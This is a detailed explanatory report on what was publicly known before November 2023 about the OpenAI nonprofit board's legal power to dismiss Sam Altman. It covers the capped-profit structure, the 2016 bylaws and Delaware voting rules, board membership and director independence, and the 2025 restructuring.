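# What was publicly understood before November 2023 about the OpenAI board's power to remove its chief executive

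## OpenAI's structure and the dismissal of November 2023

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. It began as a charity, and when it later took investors' money, it left the charity's board of directors in charge of the business. On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and one of the founders. He had his job back within five days. The dismissal startled much of the technology industry, but OpenAI had publicly described the board's authority since 2019, and Altman himself had said in June 2023 that the board could fire him.

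### A charity that needed investors

Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk launched OpenAI in December 2015. Its legal entity was OpenAI, Inc. ("the nonprofit"), a Delaware nonprofit corporation with the federal tax exemption for charities. The founders announced that donors had committed $1 billion, but most of that money never came. OpenAI (2025), in an October motion in its litigation with Musk, put donations from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million. SiliconANGLE (2024), a technology news site, reports a slightly higher figure of $137 million in cash, plus more than $100 million in cloud credits and discounts.

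Costs, meanwhile, were rising. In an April filing, OpenAI (2025) traced its change of mind to a program that played the video game Dota. The more computing power the researchers gave a general learning algorithm, the better it played, and they saw no limit to the improvement. Continuing to add computing power would cost billions of dollars a year. A charity can ask for donations, but it cannot sell shares or offer engineers equity as a start-up can.

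By 2017 the founders agreed that they needed a for-profit entity but not on who would control it. On OpenAI's account, Musk wanted to be chief executive with most of the equity and, at least at first, most of the board. Sutskever objected that this could end in a dictatorship over artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI's account comes from one side of a lawsuit and quotes emails that were private at the time. If it quotes them fairly, the founders were arguing about how to restrain a dominant chief executive before the for-profit arm existed.

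On 11 March 2019, a post by Brockman and Sutskever introduced the public to OpenAI LP, a partnership OpenAI had formed the previous September (OpenAI, 2019). They wrote that OpenAI would have to spend billions on cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and that they knew of no existing legal form that let it raise such sums while serving its mission. Their solution was a hybrid they called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, anything beyond the limit went to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board controlled the whole structure. Most of the staff, around 100 people, now worked for the partnership.

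Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, invested again in 2021, and agreed in January 2023 to put in another $10 billion. On 21 November, Fortune (2023) gave the total as $13 billion, which would leave about $2 billion for the 2021 round.

### The chain of control

A limited partnership has a general partner, who manages it, and limited partners, who supply money and have little say. The limited partners of OpenAI LP were its investors and employees. Its general partner was OpenAI GP LLC, a company that the nonprofit owned and controlled, though Brockman and Sutskever wrote of the nonprofit itself as the general partner. Whoever controlled the nonprofit therefore controlled the business.

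By November 2023 there were more layers. From the top down, they were:

1. OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit, with its board of directors.
2. OpenAI GP LLC, the managing entity, which belonged wholly to the nonprofit.
3. A holding company, in which the nonprofit, employees and outside investors had their stakes.
4. OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company. The holding company owned the larger part of it and Microsoft the smaller.

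TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* sets out the same chain as it stood in September 2025, shortly before OpenAI replaced it. Three scholars of nonprofit and tax law, Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), give the fullest legal account in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*. They add that OpenAI GP LLC managed both the holding company and the company beneath it. The board therefore did not need a vote of the holding company's owners to exercise its authority over the business.

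Accounts of OpenAI's structure differ on the names, dates and ownership of its entities. Aprill and colleagues identify the holding company as OpenAI LP, but according to OpenAI's April 2025 filing that partnership became OpenAI OpCo, LLC in January 2023. Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, a commentary written just after the weekend of the dismissal, presents OpenAI Global as Altman's response to Musk's departure in 2018, but OpenAI formed it on 28 December 2022, shortly before Microsoft's largest investment. Fortune (2023) reported on 20 November that it had seen a corporate map from late 2022 with Microsoft among the owners of the holding company, which would make sense if the map predated OpenAI Global. These discrepancies matter for dating documents but do not change who was in charge, since every account puts the nonprofit at the top.

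The nonprofit ran the whole business without needing to own most of it. Its 2021 tax return did not report the subsidiary as a "controlled entity", a tax term that depends on majority ownership, so Aprill and colleagues concluded that the nonprofit's ownership interest was 50 percent or less. They put Microsoft's share of the capped-profit company at 49 percent, but Microsoft had no right to manage the company.

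OpenAI also had a tax reason to keep that control real. In a 2003 case about a Texas hospital charity, St. David's, a federal appeals court said that when a nonprofit enters a partnership and retains control, courts presume that the partnership's work mainly furthers the charitable purpose. If the nonprofit gives up control, it loses that presumption and its tax exemption becomes harder to defend. In its tax return for 2021, OpenAI said that it kept control of the partnership through the general partner, and that the partnership agreement put charitable purposes ahead of maximising profit.

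The nonprofit at the top of OpenAI's structure was very small. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 lists two employees and net assets of about $21 million, and describes the nonprofit as the governing body for all of OpenAI. Press reports in autumn 2023 valued the business at $80 billion to $90 billion. Altman signed the return in November 2024, so no outsider could have read it before the dismissal.

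The arrangement is no longer in place. OpenAI's *Our structure* records that on 28 October 2025 the for-profit became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation.

### How the profit cap worked

OpenAI set the cap as a multiple of the money invested. For the first round of investors, who included Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of the entrepreneur Reid Hoffman, the multiple was 100. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most

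$10 million × 100 = $1 billion.

If this stake had returned a total of $3 billion before the cap was applied, the investor would have kept $1 billion and the nonprofit would have received the other $2 billion. If it had returned $500 million, which is 50 times the investment and very high by venture capital standards, the investor would have kept all of it. In general, if *I* is the sum invested, *m* the cap multiple and *V* the return before the cap, the investor got the smaller of *V* and *m* × *I*, and the nonprofit got the rest.

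OpenAI negotiated the multiple in advance with each limited partner, and in 2019 it expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. At a hypothetical multiple of 20, the return on the same $10 million would have been capped at $200 million.

So the cap limited returns only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale, which was the intention. OpenAI wrote in the 2019 announcement that, if it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff. Short of that, a first-round investor's financial interest looked much like that of an investor in any other start-up. The cap governed how proceeds were divided, not who made decisions, so an investor far below the limit had no more say over the chief executive than one who had reached it.

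### What the directors owed, and to whom

Directors of an American corporation, charitable or commercial, have fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and act with reasonable prudence. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the organisation's interests ahead of their own. Businesses and charities differ in whom or what their directors serve.

In an ordinary company, directors serve the corporation and its shareholders. The shareholders elect the directors and can replace them if they dismiss a chief executive for reasons the shareholders dislike. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders. According to Aprill and colleagues, its directors owed their duties to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes. Confino (2023), reporting for Fortune three days after the dismissal, drew the same contrast, writing that the board did not answer to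 shareholders or any other owners. The nonprofit's bylaws governed how directors gained and lost their seats.

The nonprofit's purpose was broad. In the 2015 certificate of incorporation, the founders wrote of funding research into artificial intelligence and of technology that would "benefit the public". Aprill and colleagues quote this text as though it still applied, but according to OpenAI's October 2025 motion, the nonprofit amended its certificate in April 2020. From then on, its specific purpose was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Conscientious directors could easily disagree about what that required at a given time, but they could not treat the investors' returns as the goal.

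A director who honestly believed that the chief executive was leading OpenAI away from its purpose could therefore vote to remove him, even if the vote wiped out billions of dollars of other people's money. Many people found this hard to accept in November 2023. Stratechery was hostile to the whole design and called it a myth that anything other than a for-profit corporation was the right way to organise a company. Even so, it concluded that if the directors thought Altman was not building AI that benefited humanity, they had the power to fire him and were doing their job.

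The directors were subject to some supervision, because state attorneys general oversee charities. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's later restructuring plans, appealed to the attorneys general on the ground that they had authority over the nonprofit board's decisions. In a shorter version of their article, *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, Aprill, Loui and Horwitz write that charitable assets must stay devoted to charitable purposes whatever a board decides, but they doubt that regulators with depleted budgets could do much in practice. An attorney general can step in when directors neglect or abuse their duties but, unlike an owner, cannot replace them just for making an unwelcome decision.

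### 17 to 22 November 2023

On Friday 17 November the board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever (OpenAI's chief scientist), and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. OpenAI (2023) announced that day that Altman was leaving his job and the board, that Brockman would step down as chairman, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would be interim chief executive. The announcement contains no vote count, but a majority of six is four, and there were four directors besides Altman and Brockman. The stated reason was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the directors' work. Brockman resigned from the company within hours. On Sunday 19 November, after talks about Altman's return had failed, the board hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as chief executive. Shortly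 before midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join his company. On Monday 20 November about 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The two sides agreed on Altman's return on 21 November, and on 22 November he was chief executive again, under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

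This report covers what a careful reader of the public record could have known on Thursday 16 November 2023 about the OpenAI board's power to dismiss Sam Altman and its chances of making a dismissal last. Knowing the outcome can distort how we read the earlier evidence, and documents published later add to that risk. OpenAI's announcement of March 2019 had been on its website for more than four years by then, but the court filings of 2025 were not yet available.

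## The legal power to dismiss the chief executive

In November 2023 Sam Altman held two positions at OpenAI. He was the chief executive, and he was one of the nonprofit's six directors. The business he ran belonged to companies further down the structure. "Firing Altman" could therefore mean three different legal acts, which people often ran together:

- Dismissing an officer means ending someone's appointment as, say, president or chief executive. The nonprofit's board had this power over the nonprofit's officers under its bylaws, the internal rules on directors, officers and voting.
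- Removing a director means taking away a seat and a vote on the board. In a Delaware corporation without shareholders this power belongs to the members, and OpenAI's bylaws made the directors themselves the members.
- Directing the for-profit arm means giving orders to the business as its manager, including orders about who runs it. The nonprofit could do this because it owned OpenAI GP LLC, the managing entity, and because investors and employees had signed agreements that accepted its control.

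None of these acts automatically brought about another. A chief executive who was dismissed kept his vote on the board until the members removed him as a director, and if they removed him only as a director, he could continue to run the company. In a June 2015 email to Elon Musk, Altman suggested that whoever ran the new lab's team "probably shouldn't be on the governance board", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a running list of trial exhibits. The email was still private when the board dismissed Altman.

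### The bylaws of January 2016

The nonprofit's eleven-page bylaws took effect on 4 January 2016, less than a month after its incorporation. The public copy is attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit sent to California's registry of charities.

Most of the text of OpenAI's January 2016 bylaws would suit any small American charity. According to The Verge, Altman told Musk in November 2015 that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The 2016 bylaws contain no such rule and give the chief executive no special protection.

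The board elected the officers each year, and they served "at the pleasure of the Board". It could remove any of them with or without cause, so the directors did not have to prove misconduct. Removal was subject only to an officer's rights under an employment contract, which would normally support a claim for money but not a right to stay in the post. Delaware's statute adds little, because section 142 of the General Corporation Law (printed in the Delaware Code with section 141, *Board of directors*) leaves the choice of officers and their terms to the bylaws or the board.

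The officer clause in the nonprofit's bylaws may not have covered all of Altman's job. The bylaws made the nonprofit's president its chief executive, and the 2017 form lists Christopher Clark as president and Altman only as a director. By 2023 Altman was running the whole group, most of whose staff worked for the for-profit arm. To the extent that his post was in that arm, the officer clause would not have been enough, and the directors needed their authority as the arm's manager, which they held through OpenAI GP LLC.

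Directors became members of the corporation when they joined the board and stopped being members when they left. As members, they had the exclusive right to elect directors, remove them with or without cause, set the size of the board at one to seven directors, and amend the bylaws. Donors, investors and employees had no vote on these matters. A majority of the directors could exercise these rights, so it could remove the minority and choose their replacements.

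### Voting with and without a meeting

So the same people made decisions in two capacities, each with different voting rules on written consent, which is a decision made by signature without a meeting.

| | Acting as the board | Acting as the members |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant powers | Dismiss officers; direct the for-profit arm | Elect and remove directors; set the board's size; amend the bylaws |
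| Vote at a meeting | Majority of those present, if more than half of the directors in office attend | Same |
| Notice of a special meeting | 48 hours by telephone or electronic message; four days by first-class post | Same |
| Written consent | Every director must agree | A majority of all members is enough, with no prior notice |

Both consent rules follow Delaware law. Under section 141(f) of the Delaware Code, a board may act without a meeting if all its directors consent, though a corporation's own documents may restrict this further. The more permissive rule for members comes from section 228, *Consent of stockholders or members in lieu of meeting* (2024), which applies unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise.

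It would be easy to conclude from the bylaws that a bare majority could dismiss the chief executive by signing a piece of paper. It could not do so directly, because Altman was a director and could block a written dismissal by declining to sign. But four of the six directors could get there in two steps:

1. Acting as members, the four sign a consent that removes the other two from the board. They need not warn anyone.
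2. The four are now the whole board. They all sign another consent, which dismisses the chief executive.

The order is essential. In reverse, the dismissal would lack two signatures.

The other route was a meeting, which any two directors could call without the chief executive's cooperation. The notice had to give the date, place and time, but not the purpose. It had to go to every director, so Altman and Brockman would have learned that something was happening.

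A board with vacant seats may also lack the quorum it needs to act. In *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley* (Laster, 2020), Delaware's Court of Chancery, the state's main business court, considered the actions of George Farley, the last remaining director on a three-seat board, who had issued himself 25 million shares and awarded himself a salary. The court held both decisions invalid because one director could not form a quorum on that board and could not avoid the quorum rule by using written consent instead. The four OpenAI directors would not have had this problem, since four is a majority even of seven seats, the most that the 2016 bylaws allowed.

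In the same ruling, Laster distinguished between an act beyond a corporation's powers and an act within them that the wrong people authorised, or that the right people authorised in the wrong way. Under section 205 of the General Corporation Law, a court can validate the second kind afterwards. Any corporation has the power to dismiss its chief executive, so a court could probably have validated a dismissal despite a procedural mistake.

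Confino reported that Brockman, who chaired the board, did not know in advance about the meeting to fire Altman on 17 November, and that the other directors removed him from the board shortly after firing Altman. If Brockman was still legally a director when they fired Altman, and if the 2016 bylaws still applied, the directors had a procedural problem, because a meeting required notice to Brockman and a written dismissal required his signature. They did not have this problem if they had first signed a members' consent removing both men. Press reports of who learned what, and when, do not establish which papers the directors signed or in what order. Confino also found it odd that a chair would be unaware of a meeting, since chairs usually call them, but OpenAI's 2016 bylaws let the president or any two directors call meetings and did not mention a chair.

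### The clash between the certificate and the bylaws

The 2015 certificate of incorporation, in the same registry filing, states, "The corporation shall not have any members." This is hard to reconcile with the bylaws drafted a few weeks later, which have two articles on who the members are and what they may do. Under Delaware law, the certificate prevails where the two conflict.

Section 141(k) of the Delaware Code gives shareholders the right to remove directors, and section 141(j) gives that right to the members if a corporation has no shares. On a strict reading, OpenAI had therefore given the power of removal to members it did not have. As a fallback, the bylaws let the board itself remove a director, but only "if and to the extent permitted in the Certificate", and the 2015 certificate does not mention removal. An ousted director could have argued that nobody had the authority to remove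 him by majority signature.

The argument would probably have failed. Aprill and colleagues quote a note from the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes summaries of American law, on how Delaware charities usually work. The members and directors are often the same people, and if a charity's documents do not mention membership, whoever elects the directors counts as a member. The note does not quite fit OpenAI, because its documents did mention membership, in contradictory terms. Still, whoever drafted the certificate most likely meant to rule out members from outside the board.

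The clash affected only the removal of directors. The board could dismiss an officer whether or not the corporation had members, though without a members' consent the directors would have needed a properly called meeting to do so.

### Were the 2016 rules still in force?

The copy of the bylaws in the California registry was nearly eight years old when the board dismissed Altman, and there is good reason to think the rules had changed. The nonprofit had nine directors in early 2023, although the 2016 bylaws allowed only seven. The directors had much more likely amended the limit than ignored it, since a majority of them could amend it by signature.

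OpenAI also amended its certificate of incorporation in April 2020, and the two versions are easy to confuse. The Verge lists one trial exhibit as the articles of incorporation filed on 8 December 2015, but the purpose clause it quotes matches the 2020 wording, not the certificate that California holds. The 2020 certificate might also have dealt with the contradiction over members.

A simple majority of the nonprofit's board seems to have remained enough to fire the chief executive until October 2025. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Drecksler, 2026) attributes this to an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk. Drecksler writes an e-commerce newsletter and reported on the court documents second-hand, so the article is weak evidence for the rule's exact wording. The account is consistent with Delaware's default rule, under which a majority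 of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum acts for the board.

A reader in 2023 could therefore have been confident that a majority of directors could lawfully dismiss the chief executive. They would have had reason to be much less confident about the procedure, because the 2016 text, which covered the notice period and consent rules, was probably out of date.

### What the public could find

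California's registry stamped the bylaws as received on 28 August 2017, more than six years before the dismissal. A reporter who knew some charity law and knew that OpenAI was a charity operating in California could have found them without inside contacts, because the state instructs every corporation that registers to attach its articles and current bylaws. Aprill and colleagues cited the certificate from the registry in January 2024.

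Another route was the nonprofit's application for tax exemption, submitted in September 2016. American law requires charities to disclose these applications, and OpenAI gave its own to the Associated Press. The AP used it mainly to trace how OpenAI's purposes and finances had changed, in a story ABC News published in October 2024 as *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

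OpenAI had also stated in its tax filings that it would provide its governing documents on request. Asking for them would have been the best way to get the current bylaws rather than the 2016 version. In January 2024 WIRED reported that it had asked for the documents and that OpenAI had refused, saying its policy had changed. The refusal shows that access depended on OpenAI's willingness to honour the offer, but it came after the crisis, when the documents had become sensitive, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would have answered a stranger in, say, 2020.

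The agreements that gave the nonprofit its authority over the business were harder to obtain than the charity's rules for removing a director, which the public could read at least in an old version. Aprill and colleagues, specialists in this area of law, relied on OpenAI's website for the terms of the capped-profit company's operating agreement and on the summary in OpenAI's tax return for the partnership agreement. The public therefore had only OpenAI's own descriptions of the rules for managing an $80 billion business.

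### Who could overrule the board

A court could overturn an invalid dismissal. Section 225 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets the Court of Chancery decide who validly holds a corporate office. Ousted executives use it, though Altman and Brockman did not. *Klaassen v. Allegro* (Laster, 2013) concerned Eldon Klaassen, who owned nearly all the common stock of a software company whose board had replaced him as chief executive. He asked the judge to declare that he still had the job. He also claimed to have removed two directors by written consent, but the company disputed that the consent was effective. In such cases, the court decides whether the directors acted validly, not whether it would have kept the chief executive.

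State attorneys general could intervene as overseers of charities. Aprill and colleagues describe Delaware's attorney general as the most direct protector of the nonprofit's purposes, but call the state "remarkably hands-off" in regulating nonprofits. California's attorney general may have authority over charitable assets in that state, where OpenAI does much of its business, but only Delaware has authority over questions about who sits on the board. The federal tax authority's oversight is even less direct. It can require a charity to serve a valid charitable purpose, but is generally unconcerned with whether that purpose is the one in the certificate of incorporation.

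The lawyers were less sure about private lawsuits. Aprill and colleagues thought that directors who had lost their seats might be able to sue the remaining ones on the charity's behalf. Their own footnote makes this look doubtful, because Delaware reserves such suits for members, and OpenAI's 2016 bylaws ended a director's membership when they left the board. A director would therefore have been safer suing before the vote. The Delaware attorney general or a court could also authorise a private party to bring a claim, though the three scholars considered this rare.

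Musk later tried something similar from outside OpenAI. In April 2026, as part of his suit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, he asked a federal court to remove Altman as chief executive and as a director (Bloomberg, *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms*, 2026). The following month a jury found that he had sued too late (KTVU, *Live updates*), which left open whether a court would remove OpenAI's chief executive at the request of a founder and donor.

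Investors and staff had no legal means of reversing a dismissal, though they had other means of doing so. Fortune wrote at the time that the investors' share of the profits gave them no influence, and one investor told the magazine that the board had not kept investors informed. Employees could resign or threaten to, but neither they nor Microsoft had a vote.

### The power after October 2025

The restructuring of October 2025 moved the decision to dismiss the chief executive from the nonprofit's board to the board of the business, which is now a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. Taylor (2025), writing as chair in *Built to benefit everyone*, said that the nonprofit "remains in control", which is correct in one important respect. OpenAI states that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. It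 does so through special voting rights that no other shareholder has, so this power does not depend on its 26 percent stake.

Appointing a company's directors gives less direct control than managing the company. Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit's board could give orders to the business through OpenAI GP LLC. Now the company's own board dismisses the chief executive, and by Drecksler's account its new bylaws require the votes of two-thirds of the directors who are not employees. Drecksler adds that Altman would need only two supporters besides himself on a board with seven voting members. That seems slightly off, because four of the six other directors would make two-thirds, so Altman would need three supporters to block a dismissal unless the rule requires more than two-thirds.

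If the company's board were reluctant to dismiss him, the Foundation could in principle replace that board's directors with people who would. But the Foundation's directors would have to act against a board on which most of them also sit. Not For Private Gain had objected to an earlier version of the plan, arguing that a controlling shareholder would not have enough power over the company's board. The campaign also warned that the company's directors would no longer have a primary duty to the charitable mission.

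The final terms partly met the second objection. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. The Foundation also keeps its own safety committee. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), the committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The Foundation can therefore stop a release directly, but it must go through the company's board to remove the chief executive.

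Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that these protections were stronger than those in earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. She was less comfortable with the overlap between the boards, because people who sit on both would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two of the Foundation's eleven directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, are only non-voting observers on the company's board.

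## Who sat on the board, and what "majority independent" meant

A majority of the nonprofit's directors could dismiss Sam Altman, so his position depended on who the directors were. From March 2019 to November 2023, three of them were OpenAI executives: Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The others were outsiders, meaning only that they did not work for OpenAI. There were five outsiders in 2019, six in 2022 and three when the board dismissed Altman.

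### The directors from 2019 to 2023

Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, compiled the day after the dismissal, reconstructs the membership from archived web pages, tax returns and directors' LinkedIn profiles. Most of this material had been public for months or years, but Loeber describes people in the technology industry asking that weekend who was on the board. The table combines his dates with OpenAI's announcements and the names in each tax return, which come from *Openai Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of charities.

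| Director | Position | Joined | Left before 17 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Executive | December 2015 | No |
| Greg Brockman | Executive | By end of 2017 | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | Executive | By end of 2017 | No |
| Holden Karnofsky | Outsider (Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker) | March 2017 | Autumn 2021 |
| Reid Hoffman | Outsider (investor, LinkedIn founder) | March 2018 | January 2023 |
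| Adam D'Angelo | Outsider (chief executive of Quora) | April 2018 | No |
| Sue Yoon | Outsider | September 2018 | November 2019 |
| Tasha McCauley | Outsider (technology entrepreneur) | By end of 2018 | No |
| Shivon Zilis | Outsider (executive at Neuralink) | 2019 or 2020 | March 2023 |
| Will Hurd | Outsider (former congressman) | May 2021 | July 2023 |
| Helen Toner | Outsider (Georgetown University) | September 2021 | No |

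Zilis's starting date is uncertain. OpenAI's post of 11 March 2019 named her as a director and left out Yoon, but the tax return for 2019 lists Yoon and not Zilis. Loeber found that OpenAI's new home page, published the same day as the post, also listed Yoon. The post may have been premature or wrong. Both women were outsiders, so either way the board had eight directors in 2019, five of them from outside.

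Sources also differ on the size of the board around 2022. The tax return for 2021 names ten directors because it lists everyone who served during the year, including Karnofsky, who left that autumn shortly after Toner arrived. OpenAI reported nine voting directors in its return for 2022, which matches the names for that year. But the public could not have read that return before the dismissal, because the tax authority had only recently published it when The Verge ran a short item in December, according to that item, *A peek inside the black box that is OpenAI’s finances* (2023). The latest return available in November was the one for 2021, and its schedule of subsidiaries, OpenAI's *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), bears a submission date of 15 November 2022. A reader who took its ten names for the current board would have counted four directors too many.

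The directors had probably raised the 2016 bylaws' limit of seven by March 2019, when OpenAI announced a board of eight.

### How the departures of 2023 became known

OpenAI announced both of the directors who joined in 2021, Hurd on 3 May (OpenAI, 2021) and Toner on 8 September (OpenAI, 2021), in posts that quoted Altman and Brockman. Loeber found no official announcement that Hoffman or Yoon had joined in 2018, and no source on how McCauley came to the board. When Karnofsky left, his name disappeared from the website between October and November 2021 without a press release. Loeber mentions no announcement by OpenAI for any of the three directors who left in 2023.

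Hoffman left in January, according to his LinkedIn profile, but the press reported it only in March. He cited possible conflicts with his investments, and Newsday (2023) adds that he had co-founded another AI company the year before. Zilis resigned on 23 March. Loeber could not find a reason, but a reader who commented on his timeline attributed her exit to Elon Musk's growing criticism of OpenAI, citing an article that the news site Semafor published the day after she resigned. Zilis worked for Musk's company Neuralink and had children with him. Hurd left on 13 July to concentrate on his campaign for president, which was sensible because the nonprofit's certificate forbids it to take part in political campaigns.

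The same reader cited a second Semafor article to argue that Altman had forced Hoffman out. That article appeared on 19 November, two days after Altman's dismissal, so it could not have informed anyone's view of the board beforehand.

A Forbes story, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *These Are The People That Fired OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, says OpenAI first listed its directors online in July 2023, after all three had left the board. Loeber found lists from 2019 and 2021, so that can't be quite right, though it may be true of one particular page. By late July, anyone who visited the website could see that OpenAI had six directors. Loeber thought the changes had got little attention because there was always bigger news about OpenAI.

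### Four of seven, then three of six

Altman told a Senate judiciary subcommittee in written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), that the board "remains majority independent". He added in the next sentence, "Independent directors do not hold equity in OpenAI."

The hearing took place on 16 May, but OpenAI's copy of the testimony gives 22 June as the date of submission. The same seven people were directors on both dates. Four of them, D'Angelo, Hurd, McCauley and Toner, were outsiders, so the claim that a majority of the board was independent was true if "independent" meant from outside the company. Hurd left three weeks after 22 June, leaving three outsiders on a board of six, and the claim was false for the next four months. It was true again when OpenAI repeated it in the announcement of Altman's dismissal, because the removal of Altman and Brockman had left three outsiders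 on a board of four.

If having no equity were enough to make a director independent, the board of six would have had an independent majority. That majority would have included Altman, who said at the May hearing that he had no equity in OpenAI, even though he was chief executive. OpenAI does not seem to use "independent" this way. On its current list of directors, it names ten as independent and puts Altman in a separate category as chief executive. The sentence about equity makes more sense as a further condition for directors who were already outsiders.

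Under the federal tax form's own test, a director is not independent if the charity or a related company employs them, pays them more than a small sum for other work, or has certain business dealings with them. OpenAI reported only four independent directors out of eight for 2020, although five were outsiders. The likely reason for the difference is pay, because OpenAI answered "no" to the form's questions about business dealings with directors. ProPublica's figures show that Zilis was the only outsider paid that year, receiving $200,000. This was probably for work other than serving on the board, because the form disregards reasonable directors' fees. In 2022 Zilis and Hurd received $75,000 each, and OpenAI still reported six independent directors out of nine.

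OpenAI signed the 2020 return in November 2021, well before Altman's testimony. By the tax form's test, exactly half the board had been independent less than three years before that testimony, so the word "remains" implied more continuity than the return showed.

OpenAI had described a different rule in 2019, under which only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. The board of six would have met that rule even if Brockman and Sutskever both had stakes. Hurd's departure therefore made Altman's statement to the Senate out of date but did not break the 2019 rule.

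### How many votes the outsiders needed

With every director present, dismissing Altman took more than half the votes on the board.

| Period | Directors | Outsiders | Votes needed | Could outsiders do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 to January 2023 | 9 | 6 | 5 | Yes, with one vote to spare |
| January to March 2023 | 8 | 5 | 5 | Only if all five agreed |
| March to July 2023 | 7 | 4 | 4 | Only if all four agreed |
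| July to November 2023 | 6 | 3 | 4 | No, they needed an executive |

In 2022 the board had six outside directors, and any five of them could have dismissed Altman without an executive's vote. After Hoffman left in January 2023, the outsiders could do so only if they all agreed. When Hurd left in July, they lost their majority and needed an executive for the fourth vote, which Sutskever provided in November.

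Attendance could have made a slight difference. If the 2016 voting rules still applied, a board of six needed four directors at a meeting, and a majority of those present decided. The three outsiders could outvote one or two executives, but they would tie if all three executives attended and lack a quorum if none did. The executives could therefore always block a dismissal by acting together.

According to the 2019 post, directors with a financial stake could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and staff might conflict with the mission. OpenAI gave payouts as an example, and there is no public sign that anyone applied the rule to the choice of chief executive. If someone had, and if Sutskever had a stake, he could not have voted with the outside directors, and Brockman might have lost his vote too.

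The smaller board of November 2023 made it harder for outsiders to remove Altman on their own. Four of its six directors had to agree, or two-thirds, compared with five of nine in 2022, or about 56 percent, and in 2022 all five could have come from outside. After the dismissal, many people nevertheless complained that the board had made removal too easy. BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* pointed out that four people could make sweeping changes at a company reportedly worth $80 billion. It quoted Marissa Mayer, the former chief executive of Yahoo, who said that most companies of OpenAI's size and consequence had 8 to 15 directors, most of them independent.

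Loeber thought the dismissal would have been less likely if Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd, or even one of them, had still been on the board. The arithmetic only partly supports this. With all three, the board would have had nine members, and the four who removed Altman would have needed a fifth vote. With only one, the same four would have won by four to three, unless the extra director had changed somebody's mind.

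### What the equity test left out

A director without equity does not get richer when the business gains value, which removes one reason to protect a successful chief executive. The equity test does not cover business or personal ties, or how much a director depends on the chief executive for information.

D'Angelo had the clearest business tie to OpenAI. His company, Quora, announced an AI chat platform called Poe in February 2023, according to The Nightly's *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board*. Poe partly relied on OpenAI's technology and partly competed with OpenAI, and Loeber thought D'Angelo should have resigned when he began working on Poe. It is hard to say how such a tie would affect a director's judgment, since a customer has reason to stay on good terms with Altman but a competitor might be glad to see him go.

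OpenAI's 2016 bylaws contain a stricter standard, but only for the committee that oversees the accounts. Staff could not sit on that committee, and neither could anyone with a material financial interest in an entity doing business with the nonprofit. D'Angelo might have met the rule as worded, because Quora's dealings were with the for-profit arm, but the rule seems meant to exclude directors like him. OpenAI has consistently treated him as independent. In its return for 2023, it counted him and the other two directors then in office as independent, and it still lists him that way today.

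Hoffman's case was different because his charitable foundation was one of the first investors in the capped-profit company. The foundation's stake was not his personal equity, so he could meet the test even though the foundation stood to gain from the business. OpenAI must have counted him as independent in 2022, since it could only reach six by including every outsider.

Loeber also questioned the independence of Toner and McCauley, who both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Loeber suspected that Karnofsky had picked her to take his seat. These connections might have made the two directors likely to vote together, but they gave neither director a reason to protect Altman, so they are weak evidence that the board could not supervise him.

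Aprill and colleagues define independent directors much as OpenAI does, as having no interest in the for-profit entities. They also quote a summary of Delaware law under which it is a question of fact whether a director's interest is serious enough to taint a particular decision. A director whom OpenAI called independent could therefore be too conflicted to vote on some matters but not others.

How much directors depended on the chief executive for information is harder to see from outside, but the 2016 bylaws give some idea. The president, who was also the chief executive, presided at board meetings. Directors could rely in good faith on what the officers told them, and they had a right to inspect the nonprofit's books. In practice, an outsider with another job would learn most of what they knew about OpenAI from the people they were supposed to supervise. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were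 also unpaid, which meant they had no fee to lose but gave them little reason to spend more time on OpenAI.

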